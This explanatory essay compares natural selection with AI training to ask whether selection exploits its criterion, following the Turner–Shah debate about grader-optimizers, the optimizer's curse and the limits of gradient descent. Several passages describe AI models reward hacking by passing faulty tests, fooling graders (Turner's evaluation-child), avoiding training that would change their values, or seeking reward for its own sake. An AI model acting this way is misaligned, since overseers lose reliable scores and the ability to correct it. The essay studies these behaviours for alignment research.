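# Natural selection and fitness: do selection processes exploit their criterion?

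## What selection, fitness and a grader are

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become more common from one generation to the next. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea in 1858, and Darwin used it to explain how the vertebrate eye could arise without a designer. In artificial intelligence (AI), training is the process by which a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs do well on some measure. Both processes keep or strengthen some variants at the expense of others. The criterion is whatever determines which variants are favored, which is reproduction in nature and a computed number in AI.

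This likeness has brought evolution into a debate among researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Some hold that an AI that aims at a good mark will cheat its grader, but that sound training need not produce an AI with that aim. Others reply that training itself searches for good marks, so the problem returns whatever the AI aims at. Both sides can appeal to evolution, the longest-running selection process we can study. They want to know whether something selected by a criterion exploits it, that is, does well by the criterion in a way that defeats the purpose it served.

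### Natural selection

Darwin compared nature to a breeder who lets only some pigeons or dogs reproduce, though in nature no one chooses. Every population, even one of slow-breeding elephants, would keep growing if nothing checked it, but hunger, predators, disease and bad weather leave only some animals to reproduce. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, and the cubs tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population.

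In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. First, individuals differ in body and behaviour. Second, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment. Third, parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do the same. These principles work as a rough sketch, though philosophers have since found populations that satisfy them without changing and others that change despite violating them.

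Parents pass genes to their offspring. A gene is a stretch of DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary information, and an allele is one of the alternative versions of the sequence at a given place in the DNA. An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup, or just the alleles it has for one gene. Its phenotype is the set of traits it shows, which its genes and surroundings produce together. Animals and plants mostly inherit two alleles for each gene, one from each parent. An allele is dominant if it masks the other, so that a single copy is enough to produce the trait, according to the *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

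The peppered moth shows all of this in a single gene. An allele C makes the moth dark, and C is dominant, so genotypes CC and Cc give a dark phenotype and only cc gives a pale one. Some other alleles give intermediate shades. Dark moths became common in Britain when soot blackened the trees, and they have declined steeply since about 1970. The textbook explanation was that birds eat whichever moths stand out against the bark, but by the 1990s many biologists doubted it. To test it, Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in a garden near Cambridge, at low, natural densities, and recorded which were missing four hours after sunrise. Through binoculars he saw birds take about a quarter of the missing moths. He died before he could publish, and Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his data in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). A dark moth's chance of surviving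 the day was about 91 per cent of a pale moth's, with an uncertainty range of 84 to 97 per cent. Among wild moths trapped nearby, the dark share fell from 12 per cent in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007.

Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type of organism or gene in a given environment. Biologists have several competing definitions, and Abrams (2012), in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness*, quotes a colleague's description of fitness as "Something everyone understands but no one can define precisely". Fitness here belongs to the type, not the individual, so a dark moth that escapes every bird by luck does not make dark moths fitter. Fitness also depends on the environment, since the same allele that lowers a moth's chance of survival on clean bark once protected it on sooty bark.

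Given the fitness of each genotype, a short formula predicts the next generation. Write p for the share of C among all copies of the gene in the population and q for the share of the other allele. Let w₂, w₁ and w₀ be the fitness of moths with two, one and no copies of C. If mating is random, the share of C a generation later is

p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²)

Suppose that half the copies are C, that dark moths of either genotype have fitness 0.9, and that pale moths have fitness 1. Then p′ is 0.45 divided by 0.925, so C drops from 50 per cent to 48.6 per cent. The difference of 0.1 is realistic, because Cook and colleagues estimated that being dark reduced fitness by between 0.1 and 0.2 per generation. Biologists calculate fitness to describe selection, but the selection itself happens because birds eat some moths and the survivors lay eggs, and nothing in that process consults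 a fitness value.

### Training an AI model

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a picture or a question, into an output. Their behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a model, engineers choose a loss, a formula that measures how far the model's outputs fall short of the desired ones. Gradient descent then repeatedly changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to finding the bottom of a valley in complete darkness by repeatedly putting down a ball, letting it roll a little way and stopping it.

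One step looks like this. For a parameter θ and a loss J,

new θ = old θ − ε × (slope of J at the old θ)

where ε, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step. Take a toy model with one parameter, which predicts the price of a flat as θ times its floor area, and let θ be 1. For a flat of area 2 the model predicts 2, and the true price is 6. If the loss is half the square of the error, it stands at 8, and its slope is −8. With a learning rate of 0.1 the step raises θ to 1.8. The prediction moves to 3.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. Provided that the steps are small enough, the loss goes down each time until the slope is nearly flat. The ball may then be at the bottom of a minor hollow with a deeper valley next to it, since gradient descent guarantees only a local minimum.

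Often there is no true price to compare with, only a way of judging how well things went. Reinforcement learning deals with such cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with the example of a thermostat that observes the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. After each round, the training program adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more probable, and in time the heater comes on when the room is cold. When the policy is a neural network, the program again changes all the parameters slightly, moving them up the slope of the expected reward.

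For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the whole reply. No instrument can measure whether a reply is good, so developers collect people's choices between pairs of replies and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. The reward model's output is then used as the reward. Lambert calls this reward a proxy. A proxy is something that usually goes together with a goal and that someone uses or pursues in its place. Developers now add another stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

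A grader is a procedure that assigns a number to a plan, an action or a model's output. The thermostat's temperature rule, the reward model and the program that checks code are all graders. The number a grader assigns is a score, which here means a criterion that someone computes or measures and that can therefore differ from what they wanted. Breeders also use scores when they weigh their pigs or count eggs. It is much less clear whether an undisturbed population of moths is subject to any such score.

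Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't Get Reward* argues that in the ordinary set-up the model never receives anything, so reward is not like a biscuit that it comes to want. The training program computes the reward and uses it to change the parameters, so the model then acts a little differently. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. Eventually there is a dog that sits on command, though no dog has been given a biscuit. The comparison is loose, because gradient descent alters one model instead of culling a population. But it shows that a criterion can shape a thing that doesn't represent the criterion, let alone want to satisfy it.

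### Four senses of exploitation

Suppose an athletics club wants fast sprinters. Each candidate runs 100 metres alone, in a lane of their choice, and an automatic stopwatch records the time. The club keeps the candidates with the lowest times. The next year, each runner it kept brings a younger sibling, who is about as fast and takes the same lane out of family habit. The stopwatch is faulty and starts half a second late in lane 1.

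A lane 1 runner who needs 11.6 seconds is recorded at 11.1 and beats a lane 5 runner who needs 11.3. Lane 1 families take more of the places each year. Their runners don't know about the fault and run as hard as they can, but the club ends up with a slower team than its records show. This is exploitation by the search, in which the selection process keeps variants that score well because of a flaw in the score, even though no variant aims at the flaw.

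Now suppose that one runner checks the stopwatch against her own watch, discovers the missing half second and moves to lane 1. This is exploitation by the product, in which the selected organism or model itself aims at the score and looks for ways to raise it. Her recorded time may be identical to that of a lane 1 runner who knows nothing about the error, and the club will keep them both for the same reason. Their behavior differs once someone repairs the stopwatch. The unaware runner stays in lane 1 and loses the advantage, while the other inspects the finish-line sensor for a new way to lower her recorded time.

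The club also has a relay team, and it decides who stays in the team by timing each member's leg from handover to handover. One member takes the baton as late as the rules allow and passes it on as early as he can. His own time is excellent because he carries the baton a shorter distance, but the awkward handovers slow the team by a second. He keeps his place while the team loses its races. This is exploitation by a part, in which a component benefits in a way that harms the whole that carries it. Again, he need not know he is exploiting the timing, since he may simply have learnt to run that way. The biological counterpart is a gene that spreads without helping its bearer to reproduce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the discovery of such genes led some theorists to treat the gene, rather than the organism, as the unit of selection.

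An outsider can also exploit a proxy, when one organism triggers a proxy that another organism, its victim, relies on. Suppose the club gives a pair of running shoes to anyone who shows a printed slip with a time under 11 seconds, because such slips have always come from fast runners. A passer-by who doesn't want to join the club can print a slip at home and collect the shoes, even though the trials never selected him for anything.

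The club's book fails to separate the innocent lane 1 runner from the schemer with her own watch because the trial sorts for a low recorded time, whatever produced it. A toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober devised in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) illustrates this. As the essay *From Toys to Games* describes it, balls of different sizes and colours fall through a series of levels, and the holes get narrower towards the bottom. Suppose that the smallest balls are all green and that no other ball is. Only green balls then reach the bottom, but the toy still sorts for size, since a small red ball would have got through had there been one. Likewise, an intention to cheat gets a runner through the trial only by way of the time it produces, and a mere habit that produces the same time gets through just as well.

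The same holds for an AI model in training. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a model that learns to write code and whose reward depends partly on how many tests the code passes. Some of the tests are wrong, so a model that satisfies those too gets more reward than one that writes only correct code, and training favours it. But several quite different motives would lead a model to do this. It might seek reward for its own sake, seek to survive training for the sake of some long-term goal of its own, or have a patchwork of narrow habits, such as writing in the answers that a test expects. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that many models probably finish training without learning some cheats that would have increased their reward, because they never happened to try them.

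Reward hacking is when a model gets high reward in training in a way its designers did not intend. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen complains that people often fail to distinguish this behaviour from the motive behind it. The distinction matters in practice because a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward wherever it could, while a model with a collection of separate habits probably would not.

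The same mistake is easier to make in arguments from evolution. If a simulated creature wins a contest through a bug in the simulator, that is evidence about the search, but it doesn't show that the creature intended to exploit the bug. A gene that spreads while harming its carrier is evidence about the parts of an organism, and neither the gene nor the carrier need aim at anything. The essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* discusses the familiar argument that natural selection produced people who are content to use condoms, so there is little reason to expect better of AI training. It replies that training is closer to selective breeding, because developers choose the text that a model learns from and design the rewards. Whichever view is right, condom use is evidence about what the products of selection pursue, and it doesn't show whether the search that made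 them ever benefited from a faulty measure.

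## The dispute over optimizers and graders

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner published several essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, against a common plan for building safe AI. In that plan, the system has an actor that proposes courses of action and a grader that scores them. Developers make the grader as good as they can, then try to produce an actor that aims for high scores. A grader-optimizer is an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from a grader, and Turner thinks nobody should try to build one. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner's alternative has much the same problem in a different place. The two debated this in comments under the essays and came to disagree about gradient descent as well.

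### Turner's argument

Turner's running example is an AI that is supposed to make as many diamonds as possible. His argument has three premises:

1. An agent that aims at high evaluations will look for whatever plan gets the highest one, including plans that fool the evaluator.
2. No grader that people can build will withstand such a search by a capable agent.
3. An agent can instead care about diamonds themselves, and such an agent has no reason to look for plans that only seem to produce diamonds.

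He concludes that developers should build agents that care about the thing itself.

To illustrate the first premise, Turner imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (Turner calls this boy evaluation-child), or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well (value-child). The two boys act alike at first, but as evaluation-child gets cleverer, he learns more about how his mother judges things. She has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates plans that involve him, so the boy starts to work a little less and hang around the gym a little more. Much later, he discovers that if he scribbles odd signs on a blackboard and tilts his head a certain way, his model of his mother returns a mark of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. From then on, schoolwork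 is a waste of his time. Value-child could make the same discovery but would have no reason to use it, because he cares about working hard, and scribbling on a blackboard isn't working hard.

Value-child also guards against his own weaknesses. In one of Turner's stories, he finds his friends at school talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays he will daydream through his maths class, so he makes an excuse and leaves. Turner thinks a diamond-loving AI would likewise avoid lines of thought that might lead it to mistake something else for diamonds, because that mistake would leave it with fewer diamonds. It could still make mistakes, but it wouldn't be looking for ways to make them.

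Turner bases the second premise on the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with their length. Suppose the grader is a panel of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would yield. He argues that at least one possible plan would confuse the panel into writing down a huge number. Making the grader smarter as the actor gets smarter does not help either. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, but not when the inventor knows how the grader judges and designs the plan to fool it. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an intelligence at the actor's level, and about 90 per cent confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

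These are personal estimates, and the premise is false as a claim about every conceivable grader. A correspondent pointed out to Turner that a grader could give 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. No plan could fool that grader. Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim to plans that we could not have specified ourselves, which still covers most of what anyone would want a powerful AI for. He also expects little trouble when an agent has only a few actions to choose from.

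He also limited the argument to how the trained agent makes decisions, which people often overlook. Developers can still use a grader in training. If they watch an AI move around a room and give it a reward of 1 whenever it touches a diamond, they are grading it, but the AI need not come to aim at the grade. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner writes that "Loss functions chisel circuits into networks." A circuit is a part of a network that performs a particular computation, such as spotting a diamond and heading towards it. Reward strengthens the circuits that led to the touch, and those circuits steer the AI after training. A sculptor's chisel doesn't have to look like the statue, and similarly a reward might be useful for shaping an agent even if it would be a terrible goal for the agent to have.

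Turner thinks that reward circuitry in the brain shaped what people care about without making them care about the circuitry's output above all else. He warns that this comparison is with learning in a single lifetime and is "not the usual evolution analogy".

### The optimizer's curse

Turner describes the danger as an extreme form of the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, because an option is more likely to be picked when the error is in its favour. In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in the estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so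 the chooser overestimates the value of the chosen option by that amount on average.

The more options there are, the larger the disappointment. If all the options are worth the same and the errors are independent, the expected error of the winner is the expected largest error:

| Number of options | Expected largest error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

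The expected largest error grows slowly with the number of options. For n options, it is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, and going from 1,000 options to a million adds less than two.

Real differences between the options reduce the curse. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the example of three options with evenly spaced true values. With a gap of one standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error), and the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the chooser picks the best option 98 per cent of the time.

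An overrated winner can still be a good choice. Suppose that the true values of 1,000 options also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that someone picks the option with the highest score. That score will average about 4.6, and half of it will be error, so the chosen option will still be about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical one. Turner quotes an unnamed colleague who made much the same point, that we have to live with the curse because the best course is still the one we predict will work best. Turner answered that "a small error is not the same as a maximal error".

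His answer depends on a kind of error that the bell curve practically rules out. Suppose one plan in a million confuses the grader so badly that it returns a score of 100. Someone who looks at 1,000 plans at random has about one chance in 1,000 of finding such a plan, while someone who looks at a million has a 63 per cent chance. Anyone who finds one and goes by the score will choose it. An agent that understands the grader may not need a million tries, because it can work out what would confuse the grader, as Evaluation-child does when he finds the blackboard trick by studying his mother. A selection process can't work this out, but it can compensate by trying a great many variants.

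Smith and Winkler propose marking down high estimates in advance, using a prior belief about how good the options are likely to be and how large the errors are. In the example with 1,000 options, this would halve every score, and the winner's 4.6 would become an unbiased 2.3. Turner objects that the prior may also have flaws, and that a wide enough search will find those too. The objection seems right for errors like the score of 100, unless whoever sets the prior has allowed for them.

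### Shah's reply

Shah starts from the plans that an AI carries out. For the AI to do difficult and useful things, those plans must have been very strongly selected from all the possible ones, however the AI works internally. In nearly every proposal that he thinks might help, people supply information about what is good, and that information influences what the plans are selected for. This can fail because a grader-optimizer may trick the grader, or because an AI that resembles value-child may have learned the wrong values.

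Shah agreed that a child with good values would be safe, but he asked how the mother had produced one instead of an "almost-value-child". This child values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He has no wish to fool his mother. She rewarded him when he tackled something difficult, and he learned a slightly different lesson from the one she intended.

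Shah made the same point with diamonds. Developers might reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real stones, and the AI might then come to value pictures. Or the AI might reach a good plan through the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". Rewarding the plan would also strengthen that thought, and the AI might eventually fill the universe with clear quartz instead of diamonds.

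Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as a loose bundle of influences on a person's decisions, so someone who loves candy would still love it if they stopped salivating at the word. He also argues that an agent does not search for flaws in its own values the way evaluation-child searches for flaws in his mother's judgement. If Turner's child liked mocha and he liked latte, that would not mean the child was looking for the greatest possible difference between their tastes.

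Shah answered that he had never asked for perfect values. A grader doesn't have to be perfect either, so long as the agent can't exploit its errors. He was worried about wrong values, not slightly incomplete ones, and an agent with wrong values puts all its ability into pursuing them.

Shah is right that the original comparison was uneven, because Turner gave evaluation-child a mother with ordinary human failings but gave value-child exactly the values she wanted. Still, Turner's mocha example points to a real difference. The quartz-maker has no reason to make its rocks less and less like diamonds, while evaluation-child gains whenever he finds a new way to be overrated. Whether this makes the quartz-maker safer depends on how far its values are from the intended ones, and neither Turner nor Shah had measurements of that distance. Shah thought it was "pretty unclear" which kind of agent would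 be better to build.

The two also had trouble saying which agents were grader-optimizers. Turner had written a short program to show how a diamond-valuing agent might plan. It starts with an empty plan, generates five changes, and adopts a change if it predicts that the new plan will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Shah said this looked like an ordinary grader-optimizer, since the program keeps changing the plan to get a higher number from the part that counts diamonds. Turner admitted he was still "somewhat confused" about exactly where the line was.

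Turner's best answer was that the two kinds of agent would think up different plans. An agent rewarded in training for high marks from a diamond-grader would have learned tricks for getting marks, and might well think of studying the grader's code. An agent rewarded for diamonds would mostly think of ways to get diamonds. Shah agreed that the agents' histories would make them different, but he said that Turner then had to show that one history was safer than the other and explain how it would come about, and that the essays had mostly left training out.

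### Whether gradient descent is a grader-optimizer

Turner defended his program with a parallel meant to show where Shah's reasoning led. The code for gradient descent seems to serve only to find parameter changes that lower the loss function's output, so by Shah's reasoning, gradient descent would have the loss function's outputs as its main motivation. Turner added that it would be silly to credit gradient descent with any motivation. His point was that lowering the loss step by step has very different properties from picking at random among all the parameter settings that minimize the loss.

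Shah did not find the parallel absurd. Apart from the talk of motivation, he thought the argument about gradient descent was right, and he thought it "a decent first-order approximation" to treat gradient descent as if it found the lowest loss. He allowed for exceptions. For example, the lowest point might lie in a narrow valley surrounded by high loss, while the points gradient descent can reach are of a very different kind.

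The dispute matters for Turner's advice to use rewards to produce an agent that cares about diamonds. If gradient descent is itself a powerful search for whatever the reward function scores highly, his advice only moves the contest between an optimizer and a grader into training, with gradient descent as the actor.

Turner answered by citing knowledge distillation, in which developers train one network, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other tokens. Turner quoted his collaborator Quintin Pope, who had cited a result from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher models.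 A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 29.5 when trained from scratch, while one of the same size that learned from a teacher with 7.1 billion parameters reached 28.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Turner argued that if gradient descent found the lowest loss that a network of a given size can reach, distillation could not reduce the training loss further.

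The Gopher result is weaker support for this than it seems, because it concerns perplexity on test documents and Turner's argument concerns training loss. A student model might do better on unfamiliar text without fitting its training text any better. The student also had help from the teacher that the other model didn't have.

Lu and Liu's experiment in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) comes closer to what Turner needs. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and never repeated any text within a run, so the loss on unseen text from the same source should be close to the training loss. One teacher had the same size and amount of training as its student and differed only in random seed, but it still lowered the student's perplexity by 1.0 per cent. The gain was 3.5 per cent on text from other sources, so teachers seem to help partly by improving generalization.

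Even here the teacher had been trained on some text that the student hadn't. But the experiment also contains a simpler proof of Turner's claim that doesn't involve a teacher. A model of this size had a perplexity of 12.1 after 50 billion tokens of ordinary training, 11.2 after 100 billion and 10.2 after 300 billion. The shorter runs therefore ended before reaching the better parameter settings that existed. Gradient descent, as developers use it, stops well short of the lowest possible loss.

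Yet the shortfall may come mostly from too little training. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation can be more efficient when resources are limited, but cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both get enough data or computing power. When the Gopher researchers used a small teacher to train a larger student, distillation sped up the beginning of training, but the gain over a whole run was fairly small. Distillation therefore shows that gradient descent is often unfinished, and gives little reason to think it gets permanently stuck in a different kind of solution.

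Shah replied that he didn't really disagree with any of this but couldn't see why it mattered. He has the stronger argument about exploitation, because a search can exploit a flawed score without coming close to the best possible score. In the toy model of flat prices, a flat of area 2 costs 6, so the right value of θ is 3. If a clerk has written down 7 by mistake, gradient descent moves θ towards 3.5, and the loss keeps falling even as the predicted price passes the true one. This happens whether or not training reaches the minimum loss, and without any step that searches for clerical errors.

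In another discussion that year, Turner gave a better argument than distillation for the limits of gradient descent. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded only for what it has done. Suppose that an agent has always earned a reward of 1 for reaching a raspberry, and that a maze now leads to a blueberry worth 100. If the agent never enters the maze, the training program never records the larger reward and cannot strengthen the behaviour that would earn it, however long training continues. Turner imagined an agent that stays out deliberately because it foresees that the blueberry would change what it wants. A critic replied that an agent with that much foresight would also foresee the reward and seek it. But a simpler agent might stay out from habit, and its training would then never reach the highest reward. A model can miss exploits in the same way, but training can still reinforce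 the ones it finds.

### What each side should expect of evolution

Shah's position suggests that wherever a score diverges from its purpose, selection should find variants that score well but serve the purpose badly. This should happen more often with more variants and more generations. Selection does not have to find the best exploit, since any flaw it can reach is enough to give some variants an advantage.

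Turner's position suggests an expectation about what comes out of the search, namely that organisms need not aim at the thing that selected them. He drew on evolution in this way himself in 2022, when he was arguing that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that want reward. People reason that if we select agents for X, we will get agents that optimize X. Turner called the inference invalid, because evolution selected for inclusive fitness and did not produce creatures that optimize it. (Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own offspring, weighted by how closely they are related.)

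Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, took the other side in that discussion. He agreed that people are poor at maximizing their inclusive fitness, but thought they had a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren and that further selection would strengthen this desire. He also thought that if one model gets a lower loss than another, that is already a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn the first. Turner granted that this might be a good argument, but said it left out the causal steps by which training would produce that model.

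Both expectations can be true at once. The athletics club's trials exploited the faulty stopwatch, even though most of the lane 1 runners just ran. So if evolution exploits a bad measure, that supports Shah, and if an animal has no interest in its own fitness, that supports Turner, but neither finding counts against the other view.

Other findings would count against only one of them. Shah's expectation would be weaker if breeders selected for a long time on a flawed measure, in a population with many variants that the flaw would favor, and still got exactly what they wanted. Turner's would be weaker if the products of selection regularly worked out the criterion and found new ways to satisfy it, for example if dairy cows drank a bucket of water before every weighing to increase their weight.

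Even if both expectations hold, we don't know whether more capable products would start to aim at the score. Christiano expects that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would get more reward in training by choosing actions for their expected reward than by just trying to complete the task, so gradient descent would tend to favour systems that choose this way. Moths provide little evidence about this, because a moth could not have formed the idea of fitness. Experiments on AI models provide more direct evidence.

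Evolution may show that what animals pursue differs from the criterion that selected them, but we need a further argument to tell whether a similar difference in an AI, such as an almost-value-child, would be a nuisance or a disaster. Shah's expectation also applies only where the score is meant to serve a purpose that it can fail to match. A breeder has such a purpose, and so does a programmer who simulates evolution to design a robot, but nobody was selecting the moths for a purpose.

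## Whether fitness is a criterion that can be exploited

The athletics club's trial went wrong because the club wanted speed but judged it by stopwatch times. Fitness could be exploited in the same way only if an organism could have high fitness and still fail at whatever fitness was supposed to stand for. Whether that can happen depends on how fitness is defined, and biologists have defined it in several ways.

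### Meanings of fitness

Sober recalls in *The two faces of fitness* that the word "fitness" once described an organism's vigour, or how well it fitted into its environment. It concerned whether the organism and its young survived, rather than how many young it had. Avoiding predators and building a good nest clearly counted, but a peacock's gaudy tail seemed to be a different kind of thing, so on this view it made sense for Darwin to separate sexual selection from natural selection.

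Biologists now usually define fitness by reproduction. Realized fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, and luck affects it a great deal. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it breeds and the other has offspring, their realized fitness differs even though their heritable traits are the same. Most philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a propensity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. An organism can be very fit and die childless, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. Expected reproductive success is a propensity of this kind.

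The expected number of offspring is not always enough to predict which type will spread. Suppose that one organism and all its descendants leave two offspring every year, while another and its descendants leave one in odd years and three in even years, and that parents die after breeding. Both average two. But numbers multiply across generations, so every two years the steady line grows fourfold and the variable line only threefold. After ten years there are 1,024 descendants of the first and 243 of the second. (The encyclopedia gives 512 for the first, which is the figure after nine years.)

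The timing of births and deaths also affects which type spreads. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues describe a type that gives birth at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time and dies at a rate of 0.1. Each individual leaves two offspring on average, and the population grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If both rates double, individuals still leave two offspring on average, but the population grows twice as fast. After a disaster has killed most of a population, the type with the higher rates spreads.

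Relative fitness compares a type with the others around it. Leaving three offspring means high relative fitness where the average is two, but low relative fitness where the average is four. Inclusive fitness also counts an individual's effect on its relatives. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to help a full sister raise three more than she could have raised alone. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so the three extra chicks count as 1.5. After subtracting the chick it gave up, the helper's inclusive fitness has risen by 0.5.

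### The charge of tautology

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and critics have complained ever since that it is empty. If the fittest organisms are by definition those that leave the most offspring, then the theory amounts to the claim that those that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness this way. In 1968 C. H. Waddington wrote that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation", gametes being eggs and sperm.

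The propensity view answers part of the objection. If fitness is a tendency to leave offspring, the fitter of two organisms will probably leave more, but may not. A difference in this tendency can also explain why one organism left more offspring than another, as fragility helps to explain why one glass broke and another didn't.

"The fitter type will probably leave more descendants" is still very close to a definition. Some philosophers, including Sober, accept that it is a necessary truth but think it can explain things anyway. Most of the theory's factual content is in the particular claims that biologists make with it. If Majerus had found that birds ate pale and dark moths equally often, the textbook explanation of the peppered moth would have been wrong, however anyone defined fitness.

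Such specific claims also help to distinguish selection from chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical biologist who estimates that two types will leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but then counts equal numbers of offspring. Either the estimate was wrong or the result was due to chance. Earlier counts cannot show which, because chance may have affected them too. The biologist has to find out how each type copes with its surroundings, for example by watching what eats it.

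### Why a variant that reproduces more has not cheated

The feature that makes "survival of the fittest" sound empty also protects fitness from exploitation. In the club's trial, a faulty stopwatch can make the recorded time differ from the runner's real speed. When a type of moth leaves more surviving offspring than other types, it becomes more common because there are more of its offspring. Its share of the population doesn't depend on a record of their number that could be falsified.

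An animal that deceives others gains fitness only if it actually reproduces more. A well-camouflaged moth fools birds, and a cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest fools the hosts. Both exploit other animals, but the caterpillars and the chick they produce are real offspring, so their gain in fitness is real too.

A variant can also do well now and badly later. Suppose that a strain of virus multiplies so fast inside its host that it crowds out the slower strains, then kills the host before spreading to anyone else. The strain becomes common while it multiplies faster than the others and disappears when the host dies. It hasn't exploited short-term copying as a proxy for long-term survival, because nothing in nature uses the number of copies on one day to decide how many there will be a month later. A biologist could be misled, though, by measuring the virus's fitness over a few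 days and expecting the result to hold for a year.

Selection can favor the wrong trait when people measure a stand-in for the one they want. For example, a laboratory that wants fast-growing bacteria might keep the cloudiest cultures, since a culture turns cloudy as it grows. A strain that secretes a cloudy slime could then be selected without growing any faster. Animal breeders take the same risk whenever they choose parents by a measurement. In a pond, where nobody selects for cloudiness, slime gives bacteria an advantage only if it helps them survive or divide.

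Ascribing a purpose to selection also creates a gap between that purpose and what selection favors. Anyone who thinks selection exists to produce vigorous animals will see the peacock's tail as a kind of cheating, because it wins mates without helping the bird escape tigers. Anyone who thinks genes exist to serve organisms will feel the same about a gene that spreads at its carrier's expense. Such a gene does harm its carrier, but it has still left more copies, so it fails only the purpose that someone ascribed to it.

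Since a wild population has no score, the fact that nothing has exploited one gives no comfort to somebody designing a grader.

### The Price equation

George Price published a general formula for the effect of selection in 1970. For any trait z that we can express as a number,

change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / w̄

Here w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w over all parents. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between offspring number and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. E is the average over all parents, so E(w Δz) measures how far offspring differ from their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. Dividing by w̄ turns both terms into changes per offspring.

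Suppose a population is half bushes and half trees. Each bush leaves three offspring, each tree leaves four, and offspring are always the same type as their parent. Let z be 1 for a tree and 0 for a bush, so the average of z is the share of trees.

The average number of offspring is 3.5. The covariance is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages, or 2 − 3.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second term is zero because offspring match their parents. The share of trees therefore rises by 0.25 / 3.5, or about 0.07, from 50 to 57 per cent. A direct count gives the same result, since four of every seven offspring are trees.

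Now suppose that one in ten of a tree's offspring grows up as a bush. For trees, Δz is −0.1, and the second term becomes 0.5 × 4 × (−0.1) = −0.2. Selection favours trees as much as before, but imperfect inheritance cancels most of the gain, so their share rises by only 0.05 / 3.5, or about 0.014.

The result would be the same if the two types left 30 and 40 offspring, because only relative fitness affects the shares. It would also be the same if the trees had no advantage and the bushes had just been unlucky with lightning. When w is the actual number of offspring, fitness is a count of plants that already exist, and the Price equation holds whatever caused that count.

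### Whether average fitness rises

The trait z can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is 0.25 in the example. If trees keep leaving four offspring and bushes three, average fitness will rise by 0.25 / 3.5, from 3.5 to 3.57.

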